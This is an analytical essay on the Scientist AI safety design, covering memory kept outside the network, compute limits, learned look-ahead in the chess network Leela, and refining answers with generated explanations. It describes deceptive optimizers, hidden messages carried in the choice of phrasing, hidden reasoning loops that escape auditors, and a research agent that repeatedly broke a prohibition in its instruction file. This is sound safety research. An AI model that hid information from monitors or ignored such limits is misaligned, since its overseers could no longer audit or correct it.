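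Summaries can matter as much as selection. *ContextEvolve* (2026) describes a system in which one component summarizes earlier programs, another chooses examples, and a third suggests a direction for the next change. Removing the summarizing component lowered the final score by 9.3% on average, more than removing either of the others, and left the system little better than a language model making a single attempt.

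AlphaEvolve also shows how much a system with frozen weights can achieve if it has a store. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For the previous 56 years, the best known method of that general kind had needed 49.

### Research agents that start each task afresh

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures what an agent carries from one research problem to the next, which none of these earlier experiments does. Five AI agents worked through sequences of three to five related machine-learning tasks, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, usually with 30 minutes for each. The agents either kept their conversation, files and results from earlier tasks or started each task with a new session and an empty workspace. The model, data and time limit were the same in both conditions, and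 the weights stayed fixed throughout.

Agents that kept their history improved faster. A quarter of the way through the time limit, their best solution so far was on average 24.0 points better, on a 100-point scale, than that of agents without a history. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead.

The researchers ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the test three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, its gain on their measure of research speed varied by up to 7.14 points, more than the average gain for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.4. The other results are harder to dismiss as noise, particularly the gains of about 21 points for Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

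They also tested written lessons separately from the rest of an agent's history. Agents received lessons that matched the task, shuffled lessons, or no lessons. Relevant lessons changed how the agents began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve the final result.

This is the cleanest test of persistent memory here, and it suggests that forgetting can mostly just slow an agent down. But a capable agent can solve each of these tasks from scratch in half an hour. When a later task requires the result of an earlier one, more time may not help. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of them, while agents with only a long context completed roughly 45%. These were not research tasks, but research often depends on earlier results in the same way. For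 example, a chemist who needs a compound from last year's work cannot quickly rediscover it.

There is much less evidence on what a research system would gain by updating its weights as it works. Weights might store knowledge that is hard to put in a notebook, such as a sense of which reactions tend to fail, and a network could apply it without first reading a thousand examples. Novikov and colleagues mention earlier work that kept training the language model by reinforcement learning during a similar search, but write that the benefits at AlphaEvolve's scale need more investigation. Such training would also reward the model for what its outputs achieve, the kind of selection the Scientist AI plan tries to avoid.

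### Learning by retraining

The Scientist AI can still learn from experiments, but only between versions. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described a research cycle in which the system forms competing theories from the data and proposes experiments that should help decide between them. People carry out or simulate the experiments, and the new observations are added to the dataset. Their 2026 plan keeps such observations out of the current training run if they result from the Predictor's own answers. Those observations can be used only in a later run, as ordinary records in an enlarged dataset.

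An ideal Bayesian reasoner with frozen weights and no memory would lose no accuracy in the end, because the posterior is the same whether the evidence arrives gradually or all at once. It could also use a new result before retraining. If D is the existing dataset and x is the new result, the probability of an answer given D and x is the same whether x is in the dataset or the query. The laboratory could therefore put a new result in the query today and move it into the dataset before the next training run. A real network only approximates the posterior, and it may use a result much better after training on it than after reading it once.

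The delay depends on how often the developers retrain. Suppose every training run starts from scratch and reads the whole dataset once. In the example with 100 batches, retraining after every batch would mean reading 50.5 million tokens, the same as if the system had reread everything. Retraining after every tenth batch would reduce this to 5.5 million, but a result could take up to nine more batches to reach the weights. Real training uses far more text and computation, so developers would have a strong reason to retrain rarely.

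In return, they get a system that people can examine between changes. Auditors can read the new records before training begins, and afterward give the old and new versions the same test questions and look for unexpected differences. If they suspect a record, they can remove it and train again, though this is expensive. A network that changed its weights after every batch would go through 100 versions, and test results for one would not necessarily hold for the next. Even so, reading the records does not let auditors read the weights, so they could approve every record and still not know how the new version uses them.

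The delay also protects the training signal. If the Predictor wrongly forecasts that a reaction will fail and the laboratory abandons it, no later result will contradict the forecast. Developers who selected networks by their accuracy after deployment might therefore favour one whose forecasts discouraged people from testing them. Training on a fixed dataset does not reward a network for discouraging tests, and Bengio and colleagues make the same point about attempts to manipulate the collection of future data.

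That argument concerns what training rewards. A Predictor that had acquired hidden agency in some other way could still influence the next dataset. In the 2025 plan, the system favours experiments it expects to be informative. If it consistently underrated experiments that would expose one of its errors, the laboratory would not run them, and the error could survive into the next version. As one safeguard, people could choose some of the experiments at random.

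### Notes in the Scaffold

Researchers need to use the results of earlier experiments before the next training run, so they need working notes. The Scaffold can hold these notes because the ban on writable memory applies only to the Predictor. Ordinary code could add each result to a log, select the relevant entries and include them in the next query.

The whole system would then have a memory, and this kind of loop could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. Moving the memory into the Scaffold doesn't remove that possibility, but it lets people inspect the notes, delete them, or stop the loop without changing the network.

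How much safety frozen weights and no memory provide depends on who writes the notes. If code records only measurements, the network can affect the log only by influencing which experiments people run. If the network writes the notes itself, it can use them to pass information from one query to a later one. Suppose the Scaffold saves statements from the Explainer to which the Predictor assigns a high probability. If the Explainer can phrase each statement in 1,000 equally acceptable ways, its choice of phrasing can carry about ten bits, so a hundred statements can carry about a thousand. That is enough to record which forecasts people acted on, even if every statement is true.

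Notes can also come to direct the work. *Organon* (2026) describes agents that ran long searches for better programs and repeatedly revised what their memory should contain. The memory began as a passive store of past attempts and came to govern which programs the agents selected and what work they assigned. This need not be sinister, since a good laboratory notebook does much the same. But a Scaffold that let a network reorganise its notes this way would also let it influence decisions that the Scientist AI plan reserves for explicit, audited code.

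People also have to be able to understand the notes they read. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra's notes were visible but written in a shorthand it had invented. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Someone who knows the game can work out that this is a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. A million tokens of similar notes about an unfamiliar area of chemistry would be much harder to audit. The Provider Adapter, which produced the higher scores, preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. In this commercial system, the more effective memory is also less open to inspection, though the comparison doesn't show that the secrecy contributed to the scores.

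A written note does not guarantee that a system will follow it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes agents that tuned the training of other models, with a file of instructions and findings carried over between jobs. It reports that an agent tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, although the file explicitly prohibited it. Code can enforce such limits. In the same project, an automatic check undid 4 of 21 changes in one run after the agent chose settings that exhausted the computer's memory. A Scaffold could block a prohibited experiment in the same way, even if the notes or the network recommended it.

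The safest notes would contain only measurements, programs and scores that code had checked. AlphaEvolve's database comes close, though a language model chose the names and comments in its programs. AlphaEvolve works because code can score every candidate, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside its scope. In a chemistry laboratory, the useful note is often a guess about why something went wrong. No program can score that guess immediately, so a Scaffold that excluded such notes would lose much of what the laboratory had learned.

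## Bounded compute, tested on a chess network that looks ahead

The Predictor has to compute its answer from the current query, whatever notes a Scaffold keeps, and engineers can limit how much computation it uses. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect such limits to discourage internal optimization. In their view, when training produces a learned optimizer, the network searches for good outputs as it runs, so training doesn't have to find them in advance. A penalty on each step of computation makes this search less favorable, and training should instead produce useful rules of thumb stored in the weights. A penalty on description length should have the opposite effect, because a search procedure can be much shorter than the rules it replaces.

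They contrasted tic-tac-toe, which a few simple rules solve, with chess. The best chess programs at the time combined a trained network with a hand-written search through possible moves. They thought a network trained to play well without this search would plausibly have to learn something like it. Such networks now exist, and researchers have studied the internals of one, Leela Chess Zero.

### The price of a side task

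A penalty on running time can remove the incentive to build search, while a cap can shorten the search and leave that incentive in place. Suppose the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues has 1,000 kinds of situation, and each unit of search takes 20 units of training effort to build. One more unit of search then adds 1 unit of optimization in each situation and takes away 20/1,000, or 0.02, for a net gain of 0.98. A penalty larger than 0.98 per unit would make search not worth building. Under a cap of five units, each unit would still bring a gain of 0.98, so training would favour a network that used all five.

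Bengio and colleagues made a related argument about the Scientist AI in 2025. Its inference network never has enough computation for exact answers, because its size, training time and computation per query are all limited. They argued that any side task, such as a long-term plan to take control, would use computation needed for predictions and make them less accurate somewhere, which training penalizes. They add that this threat needs more research.

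How strongly a compute limit discourages a side task depends on how much computation the task uses. Suppose that halving a network's computation raises its error by 5%. If the same relation holds for small changes, diverting 1% of the computation raises the error by only about 0.07%. Training would therefore put much more pressure on an elaborate plan recomputed for every query than on a rule that checks for a single topic. A network with a fixed number of layers also does the same amount of computation on easy and hard queries of equal length. On an easy query, a side task can use the spare computation without making the answer worse, although it still takes up room in the weights.

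The Scientist AI also has a length penalty, but it applies to theories and not to the network that computes answers from them. Its prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit. A penalty on the network's length would favour learned search, because it would push training to replace many stored answers with a compact search. The penalty on theories leaves the network as large as before, but it can increase the computation the network has to do. For example, the equations of quantum physics are short, but predicting the behaviour of a large molecule directly from them takes far too much computation.

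Bengio and colleagues expect limited computation to count against such theories. The inference network may also have to estimate how well each theory fits the data, and its estimates will tend to be too low for theories that require a lot of computation. For large molecules, the system would therefore come to favor the approximations of chemistry, which are less general and less accurate but need much less computation. The network would likewise underestimate the fit of a theory containing a hidden agenda if the agenda added computation without explaining any data. Like the prior, limited computation works only against agendas in theories, not against a goal in the inference network's weights.

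### Can the smallest circuit contain a deceptive optimizer?

A boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops. The smallest circuit that performs a task is a simple model of a network under extreme pressure to save computation. Hubinger and colleagues speculated that such a circuit cannot be a learned optimizer. In *Open question*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) had asked about a more specific danger, which he called a daemon. A daemon is an optimizer that predicts well because doing so serves its own goals, and it may stop predicting well when doing so no longer serves them.

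Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task could not be a daemon. Suppose a circuit forecasts rain accurately only because it computes that accurate forecasters stay in use. Some of its gates compute whether to predict well. Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that forecasts equally well and can't switch to forecasting badly, so the original was not the smallest.

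He presented this as an intuition and listed obstacles to proving it. Nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and the reasoning about whether to predict well may be so entangled with the forecasting that no efficient procedure can separate them, even if a smaller circuit exists.

A commenter raised a further problem by analogy with human evolution. People want tasty food for its own sake, which takes less computation than working out what would maximize their number of descendants. A small circuit might likewise pursue a useful subgoal directly, and keep pursuing it where it was no longer useful. The respondent agreed and limited the argument to optimizers that treat good predictions as a means to something else. An inference network that aimed to output what a knowledgeable person would assert could therefore still be the smallest one that fits its training data.

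In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Evan Hubinger (2019) argued that deceptive optimizers might survive the pressure to be small. The hope was that a deceptive network would be selected against because it needs time to check whether training is over. His counterexample is a task that requires learning, such as classifying an image according to a set of labelled examples. With enough different sets of examples, storing all the answers takes more gates than including a learning algorithm, which builds a classifier from the examples and then runs it. The pressure to save gates applies to the learning algorithm but not to the classifier it builds. An algorithm that finds a classifier quickly need not find the quickest classifier, and the one it finds might be deceptive.

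The proof assumes that for some tasks the smallest circuit learns in this way, and that on at least one task the result is deceptive. Commenters questioned the first assumption, because a circuit designed with full knowledge of the tasks could contain good rules for each of them and wouldn't need to learn. Hubinger replied that for a large enough family of problems, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, a general procedure should eventually beat a table of solutions. Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no property specific to deception. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive, so can the smallest circuit for one combined task, and the converse is trivial. The proof therefore mostly shifts the open question from the combined task to the set of tasks. Hubinger concluded that time penalties could still be part of a solution,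 though not all of it.

The counterexample describes ordinary work for a general inference network. If a laboratory puts a thousand unfamiliar measurements in a query and asks for the probability of the next result, the network has to learn from them while answering. But gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights in a network whose size engineers have already chosen, so it does not find minimal circuits. Christiano also notes that almost all realistic training has a strong bias towards simplicity. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what a trained network of limited depth contains.

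### Looking ahead in one pass

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through many possible continuations. The network can also play without this external search, and reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it does. It receives a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move after a single forward pass, which is one run through its 15 layers with no loop back to the start.

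In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this pass includes anything like calculating ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They removed the puzzles that Leela failed, and also those that a smaller version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for them. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count these as the first, second and third moves.

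Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It processes each of the 64 squares separately while passing information between them, so the researchers could test which squares mattered at each layer. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of the board, for example with a piece added or removed, then copied the internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original. If the probability of the correct move dropped sharply, Leela had been using information stored at that square. To pick out processes that the weaker network lacked, they chose alterations that affected Leela strongly but the weaker network only slightly.

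The network's choice of first move depended unusually heavily on the square where the third move would end. Disrupting that square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. In the example, the network's choice of knight move depended on information stored at h4, where the rook would land two moves later.

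They also traced how this information travels. Attention heads pass information between positions, and one head in layer 12 often passes it from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. The head has 4,096 connections between squares. Setting only the connection between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to below about 18%. Removing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

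Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of the square it moves to. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela apparently uses these connections to compute what a piece could do after it has moved. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a network's internal activity, identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

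Together, the probe and the interventions make a strong case that Leela uses look-ahead in these positions. The probe alone would show only that the information was present. But the puzzle selection favours look-ahead, and the effects were stronger in puzzles where the opponent captures on the square of the first move. Those puzzles make up 83% of the selected set and only 47% of the original one. Jenner and colleagues also followed a single line of play, whereas a search normally compares several.

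In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found some evidence that Leela compares alternative lines of play. In 609 puzzles with two such lines, disrupting the squares of one often led Leela to choose the other. Cruz also found signs in the network of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, though a probe could identify the seventh only with low accuracy. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The head in layer 12 was the most important for puzzles with an immediate recapture, but in some other types no single head had a strong effect.

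These results come close to showing internal optimization as Hubinger and colleagues define it. Nobody has yet found an explicit objective that the network uses to score lines of play, or described the whole algorithm. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that a fixed number of layers limits a network to rules of thumb.

Leela's training makes this more relevant to inference networks. Its developers trained it to reproduce the results of a tree search that used an earlier network. The search examined many positions before choosing a move, while Leela had to produce a similar answer in one pass. The lawn network similarly outputs a probability that would otherwise require a long sum. Training did much of the computation in advance, as the time-penalty hypothesis predicts, but some of what it stored in the weights was a procedure for looking ahead.

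None of this is evidence that the network has a goal beyond the game. It looks ahead through legal moves from the current board, and the version both teams studied does not receive earlier positions. Its moves do serve the outcome of winning, but its developers openly selected for that. An inference network with consequence-invariant training would have no comparable record of successful actions to imitate, except where its data describe people who plan.

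### When a habit overrides the look-ahead

A network can look ahead correctly and still output something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under the same selection criteria.

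They repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found similar look-ahead. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97.0% of cases, Leela's separate output for estimating the chance of winning rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers add a general preference for safe play. They tested this by changing the activity in layer 13 so that Leela placed less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same kind of change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4% but caused some new failures.

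The training objective didn't favor caution in these positions. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Leela probably learned to play safe because that usually works in ordinary games, and it applies the habit to rare positions where it doesn't. Nobody specified this tendency, and there is no sign of a hidden plan behind it.

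Even so, a Predictor with a similar structure could be dangerous. Suppose its middle layers estimate a 30% chance that a dam will fail, and its late layers reduce this to 5% because reassuring answers were usually right in training. An auditor who found the 30% estimate and confirmed that the calculation behind it was sound would still be mistaken about the output. The experiment also gives some reason for hope, since the researchers found the tendency and largely corrected it. But they relied on knowing the winning moves, and the Predictor's auditors often won't know the right probability.

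Researchers have found planning in other networks too. Sandmann and colleagues cite work on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on search in synthetic tasks. They also cite a study in which networks did arithmetic with many rules of thumb, although a short general procedure exists. So whether training produces a search seems to depend on more than whether one would be useful.

### What a fixed number of layers forbids

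A transformer processes all positions at the same time within each layer, but it runs the layers one after another. A 15-layer network can therefore perform a huge number of operations, but only a short sequence of steps that each depend on the one before.

In a simple puzzle, each of 1,024 numbered boxes contains the number of another box. A player starts at box 1, goes to the box whose number is inside, and takes 1,024 steps this way. A network that follows one step per layer needs 1,024 layers to find the final box, but ten are enough if it works on all the boxes at once. The first layer finds where two steps lead from every box, the second combines these results to find where four steps lead, and the tenth reaches 1,024 steps. This method computes the final box for all 1,024 starting boxes, although only one is needed.

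Some computations have no known shortcut of this kind. An example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeating this a million times. Without knowing the prime factors of the large number, the only known way to get the result is essentially to do the squarings in order. Cryptographers have used this to build puzzles that take a set amount of time to solve. Computer scientists generally believe that many other problems also require long chains of steps, but have not proved it.

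So the number of layers does not directly set how many moves ahead a network can look. Leela processes many squares at once and may recognize a familiar combination in a single step. Capping the number of layers restricts a network most when a plan is unfamiliar and each stage depends on the exact result of the previous one.

Language models can exceed the cap by writing out intermediate steps. Each new token passes through all the layers and can use the tokens before it, so a model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of computation through as many as 50,000 layers. Because people can read the tokens, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines opaque serial depth, which counts only the steps between points that people can interpret. The paper treats the computation as a diagram of connected operations, marks the inputs,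 the outputs and any readable intermediate text, and measures the longest path from one marked point to the next.

A standard transformer's depth is proportional to its number of layers. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound on depth of 21,235 for the language model Gemma 4 26B A4B, for texts of up to 256,000 tokens. This is far more than the number of layers because each layer contains many operations in sequence. DiffusionGemma, a related model that repeatedly revises a draft, has a bound of 23,571 if its intermediate drafts are readable. If they are not, the hidden chain can run through all 48 revisions, which makes the depth roughly 48 times as large. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which reduces that depth to about a third.

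A developer can calculate this limit from the architecture without understanding the weights, so a cap on depth is easier to check than most claims about a network's aims. But the limit depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version of the measure in which text rooted in natural language breaks the hidden chain of computation, and still counts as a break after ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning. The measure can therefore detect an architecture that allows longer hidden computations, but not a model that has learned to use ordinary words as a private code.

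The measure also gives the length of the chain available to a network but not what the network can do with it. Sandmann and colleagues provided a rough indication by running a tournament between the moves Leela chose after each layer. The rating was 993 after layer 5, 1,117 after layer 11 and 2,268 after the final layer, with about 60% of the total gain coming from the last three layers. The steep rise begins at layer 12, where Jenner and colleagues found the head that carries information about the third move back to the first. But nobody had trained Leela to answer early, so a network designed with only 12 layers would probably do better than Leela does after 12.

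Comparable figures for language models are easy to misread. If a model plays a game over many moves with its written reasoning turned off but can still see its earlier moves, its computation still spans many forward passes, so its score does not measure what one pass can achieve.

### Planning stored during training

A cap on computation limits how much planning a network can do for each query, but it doesn't stop the network from using the results of planning that training has stored in its weights. In the reservoir example, the network only has to recognize whether a gardener or a manager is asking and shift its answer up or down, which may take very few layers. Simulating the river, the managers' decisions and the effect of every possible forecast would take far more, but the network can skip this simulation if its weights already contain the rule for shifting the answer.

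Even then, the cap makes hidden agency less adaptable. Suppose the managers install an automatic valve that opens regardless of the forecast. A network that could search long enough might discover that it now has to influence the valve's maintenance schedule. A network with only the stored rule would keep slanting its forecasts to no effect. Leela falls between these two, because it can look a few moves ahead in positions it has never seen, but habits from training also affect its moves.

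Something in training also has to produce the harmful rule. Leela's weights contain good moves because training rewarded the network for reproducing moves that a search had already found. Training a Predictor only on a fixed dataset would not reward it for making reservoirs overflow, so the cap is most useful when combined with consequence-invariant training.

The cap restricts honest computation in the same way. With enough external search, the Leela engine finds the winning moves in the forgotten puzzles, but the network alone has the same 15 layers for a difficult position as for an easy one. A Predictor under such a cap might be asked whether a mathematical claim is true when its proof takes thousands of dependent steps. It would still return a probability, but the user could not tell from that number alone whether the network had found the proof or relied on how often similar claims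 are true.

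## Extra computation per question through generated explanations

Developers rarely keep a hard cap on computation per question, because more computation usually gives better answers. *Proof Flow* (2024), a paper on training language models to write formal proofs, notes that reasoning systems generally rely on extra computation at the time of use to write more text or try more candidate solutions. The Scientist AI design also allows extra computation. Its Predictor can answer in one pass or average over intermediate statements that the Explainer generates.

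In 2025 Bengio and colleagues went further and claimed that more computing power makes the Scientist AI safer as well as more accurate, because it brings the network closer to the single best solution of its training objective. That argument concerns training. Extra computation on one question can also bring the answer closer to the posterior, but any search inside the system can use that computation too.

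### The amortization gap

A lawn network that is too small to take the sprinkler into account has to give the same answer for every wet morning. The correct probability of rain is 0.71 when the query doesn't mention the sprinkler and 0.32 when a neighbour says it was on. If the two kinds of query are equally common, training settles on about 0.51, which is wrong for both. Solving each query separately would give both correct answers. The amortization gap is the extra error from using one network for all queries instead.

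Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the gap in systems that have two parts. A generative model turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image, and an inference network takes an image and estimates the hidden numbers behind it. The network outputs a bell curve for each hidden number, but the true posterior often has a different shape. Even the best set of bell curves may therefore miss the posterior, and the network may not output the best set. Let p be the true posterior, q the network's output, q* the best output of the permitted form, and D the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Then

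amortization gap = D(q, p) − D(q*, p)

To find q*, the researchers optimized the bell curves for one image at a time, using 1,000 images from each of the two simpler collections and 100 from the third. The errors are in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm:

| Images | Error from the bell-curve format | Amortization gap | Gap as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
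| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Simplified photographs (CIFAR-10) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

Amortization accounted for more of the error on harder images. On the photographs, a more flexible output format reduced the error caused by the format to 1.60 nats, but the amortization gap was still 42.12 nats. A larger inference network helped somewhat, leaving gaps of 3.09 nats on the clothing images and 1.11 on the digits.

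A smaller gap is not always better. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly flexible inference network generalizes worse, and that restricting its capacity can keep both parts of the system from overfitting. Cremer and colleagues measured the gap on training images, where this problem would not show up.

### Refining an estimate in several steps

Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, trained a network to narrow the gap by revising its estimate. The system starts with a rough guess at the hidden numbers and runs the generative model to see how well the guess explains the image. It then calculates how the fit would change if each number moved slightly. The network receives this information, outputs a better guess, and the cycle repeats. If λₜ is the guess after t steps and ∇Lₜ is the direction in which the fit improves fastest, each step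 is

λₜ₊₁ = f(∇Lₜ, λₜ)

where f is the trained network. An ordinary inference network corresponds to a single step.

On handwritten digits, refinement reduced the average negative log probability the system assigned to an image from 84.14 to 83.84 nats (lower is better), and results improved as the number of steps rose from 2 to 16. The gain was larger on a collection of news articles, where perplexity fell from 323 to 285. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty.

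Each step requires another pass through the network and another run of the generative model. The one-pass network had nearly the same architecture, so it used much less computation per image. A larger one-pass network might have made up part of the difference, as larger networks did in Cremer and colleagues' experiments.

*Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on vision, describes one-pass and iterative inference as the two ends of a continuum. At one end, a network maps input directly to output. At the other, a procedure makes many small improvements and evaluates its current solution each time. Iterative refinement is therefore a deliberate search for outputs that score well on an objective, which a penalty on computation was supposed to discourage. In the system of Marino and colleagues, though, the search is explicit, because engineers wrote the objective and can calculate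 at every step whether the estimate has improved. By contrast, a network that learned to refine its estimates internally might use an objective that no engineer wrote.

### How the Explainer changes an answer

In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer refines answers by generating sentences. They compare a single pass of the Predictor to fast, intuitive thinking, and the Predictor and Explainer working together to slow reasoning in words. In one of their examples, a good proof sketch may justify more confidence in a mathematical conjecture than the network's first estimate.

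Say that a query asks for the probability of a conjecture given some axioms, and a single pass gives 0.60. The Explainer proposes a sketch with two lemmas and an order in which to consider them. The Predictor gives the first lemma a probability of 0.9, and the second a probability of 0.8 if the first is true, so both are true with probability 0.72. It gives the conjecture a probability of 0.98 if both lemmas are true and 0.40 otherwise. The new estimate is

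0.72 × 0.98 + 0.28 × 0.40 ≈ 0.82

With two lemmas, code can add up every case. Twenty lemmas have over a million combinations of true and false, so the general procedure samples them. It draws a truth value for each lemma in turn using the Predictor's probability, then uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of the conjecture given those values. In this example, a draw gives 0.98 about 72% of the time and 0.40 otherwise, so the average over many draws is about 0.82. The Explainer can also propose other sketches. If another sketch gives 0.75, the average of the two is about 0.78. The system can return this number with the statements it is based on.

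No new evidence has entered the calculation. By the laws of probability, an exact posterior gives the same answer whichever lemmas one averages over. The change from 0.60 to 0.78 therefore means that the Predictor made an error, either in its first estimate or in the probabilities it gave for the sketches. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a device for saving computation, "not an independent source of truth". They expect averaging to make answers more coherent and to help with unfamiliar queries, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

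Disagreements like this one, between 0.60 and 0.82, can also improve later answers, including those from a single pass, because the training objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities. During training, when a document reports a claim, the Explainer must also include the truth of that claim among its statements, so that the Predictor learns to judge claims as well as to predict what people write.

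The Explainer can change an answer by choosing particular lemmas unless the Predictor is exact. For example, if three possible sketches would lead to answers of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.55, a network that selects which of them to propose partly determines the answer.

### Sampling lines of reasoning

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, had already tested a related method on language models, with Bengio among the researchers. They treat the reasoning Z between a question X and an answer Y as a hidden variable. In one of their examples, X is the review "A deeply moving storyline", Z is the remark that the review expresses personal feelings, and Y is the label "subjective". The probability of an answer is a sum over every possible line of reasoning:

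p(Y | X) = Σ p(Z | X) · p(Y | X, Z)

A language model can easily calculate the joint probability of the whole text for any given reasoning Z, but there are far too many possible Zs to sum over. The model also can't directly sample the reasoning that would lead to a known answer, because it generates text from left to right and the answer comes last.

Hu and colleagues therefore trained the model to write each line of reasoning with a frequency proportional to its joint probability. If only three were possible, with joint probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the model should write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Their method, a generative flow network (GFlowNet), compares a text with a shorter version that stops earlier, and adjusts the model until the ratio of their frequencies equals the ratio of their joint probabilities. The sum of all the joint probabilities cancels out of that ratio,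 so the method never has to calculate it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few high-scoring texts and drop the rest. The researchers illustrated the difference by asking GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for uniformly random integers up to 100. A standard reinforcement learning method taught it to output valid numbers but left it with strong preferences among them, since every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform one from 3.37 to under 0.0001.

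A Guardrail would need this kind of variety in its sampled explanations. If the most probable explanation of a chemical order is innocent but a less probable one involves danger, a sampler that always generates the most probable one will leave the danger out of the average.

With only ten labelled examples, the method was also 10.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning at classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Hu and colleagues report that, on integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, it outperformed both fine-tuning and standard reinforcement learning by 63%. These results compare ways of training a sampler, so they don't show how much each additional line of reasoning improves accuracy.

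The scores in this work are probabilities of text, so a familiar but false argument can score higher than an unusual correct one. In the Scientist AI, the Predictor instead estimates whether each statement is true. The GFlowNet method is a form of reinforcement learning, but it fits consequence-invariant training in one respect, because its reward comes from a fixed language model rather than from the effects of the answers on anyone.

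*Proof Flow* applies the same method to formal proofs and describes it as moving the computation needed for sampling from each use of the model to its training. The Explainer is also an amortized sampler, so it has its own amortization gap and may fail to propose a lemma that a slower search would have found.

### Readable and hidden steps

Each token of written reasoning adds one pass through the network's layers to the chain of computation. A network that looped through its layers 1,000 times, feeding its internal activity back in each time, would have as long a chain as one that wrote a 1,000-token explanation, but it would produce no explanation to read.

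The loop could also carry more information from one step to the next. Choosing one of 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits. Engineers may prefer hidden refinement because the network doesn't have to reduce each intermediate result to a token. The same capacity would let a harmful plan develop without leaving any text for an auditor to read.

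Hidden steps can sometimes be made visible. Marino and colleagues ran the generative model on each intermediate estimate and obtained a series of increasingly sharp pictures. This worked because the estimates described an image. A network estimating whether a dam will fail may have no intermediate state that anyone could turn into a picture or a sentence.

The Explainer's statements are readable and have a definite role in the answer. Anyone can recompute the 0.82 from the probabilities of the lemmas. But the statements and their probabilities don't show how the Predictor arrived at 0.9 for the first lemma, or why the Explainer proposed that lemma. The Predictor produced the 0.9 in a single pass, which may have included a search like the one in the chess network. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested that a person or another AI could ask the system to justify each part of an argument in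 more depth. If each statement is justified by three others, five rounds of such requests produce 363 statements, and the 243 in the last round still depend on single passes.

Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that training penalizes false probabilities anywhere in a chain of reasoning, so a chain cannot be plausible at each step and harmful in its conclusion without incurring a penalty. Small errors can still compound into a large one. Suppose an action does harm only if two events happen, with honest probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and harm then follows half the time. The probability of harm is 0.10. If the Predictor halves all three figures, the result is 0.0125, which is eight times too low, even though each step is off by only a factor of two. An honest single-pass estimate of 0.10 would expose the discrepancy, so a deceptive network would have to lower that estimate too.

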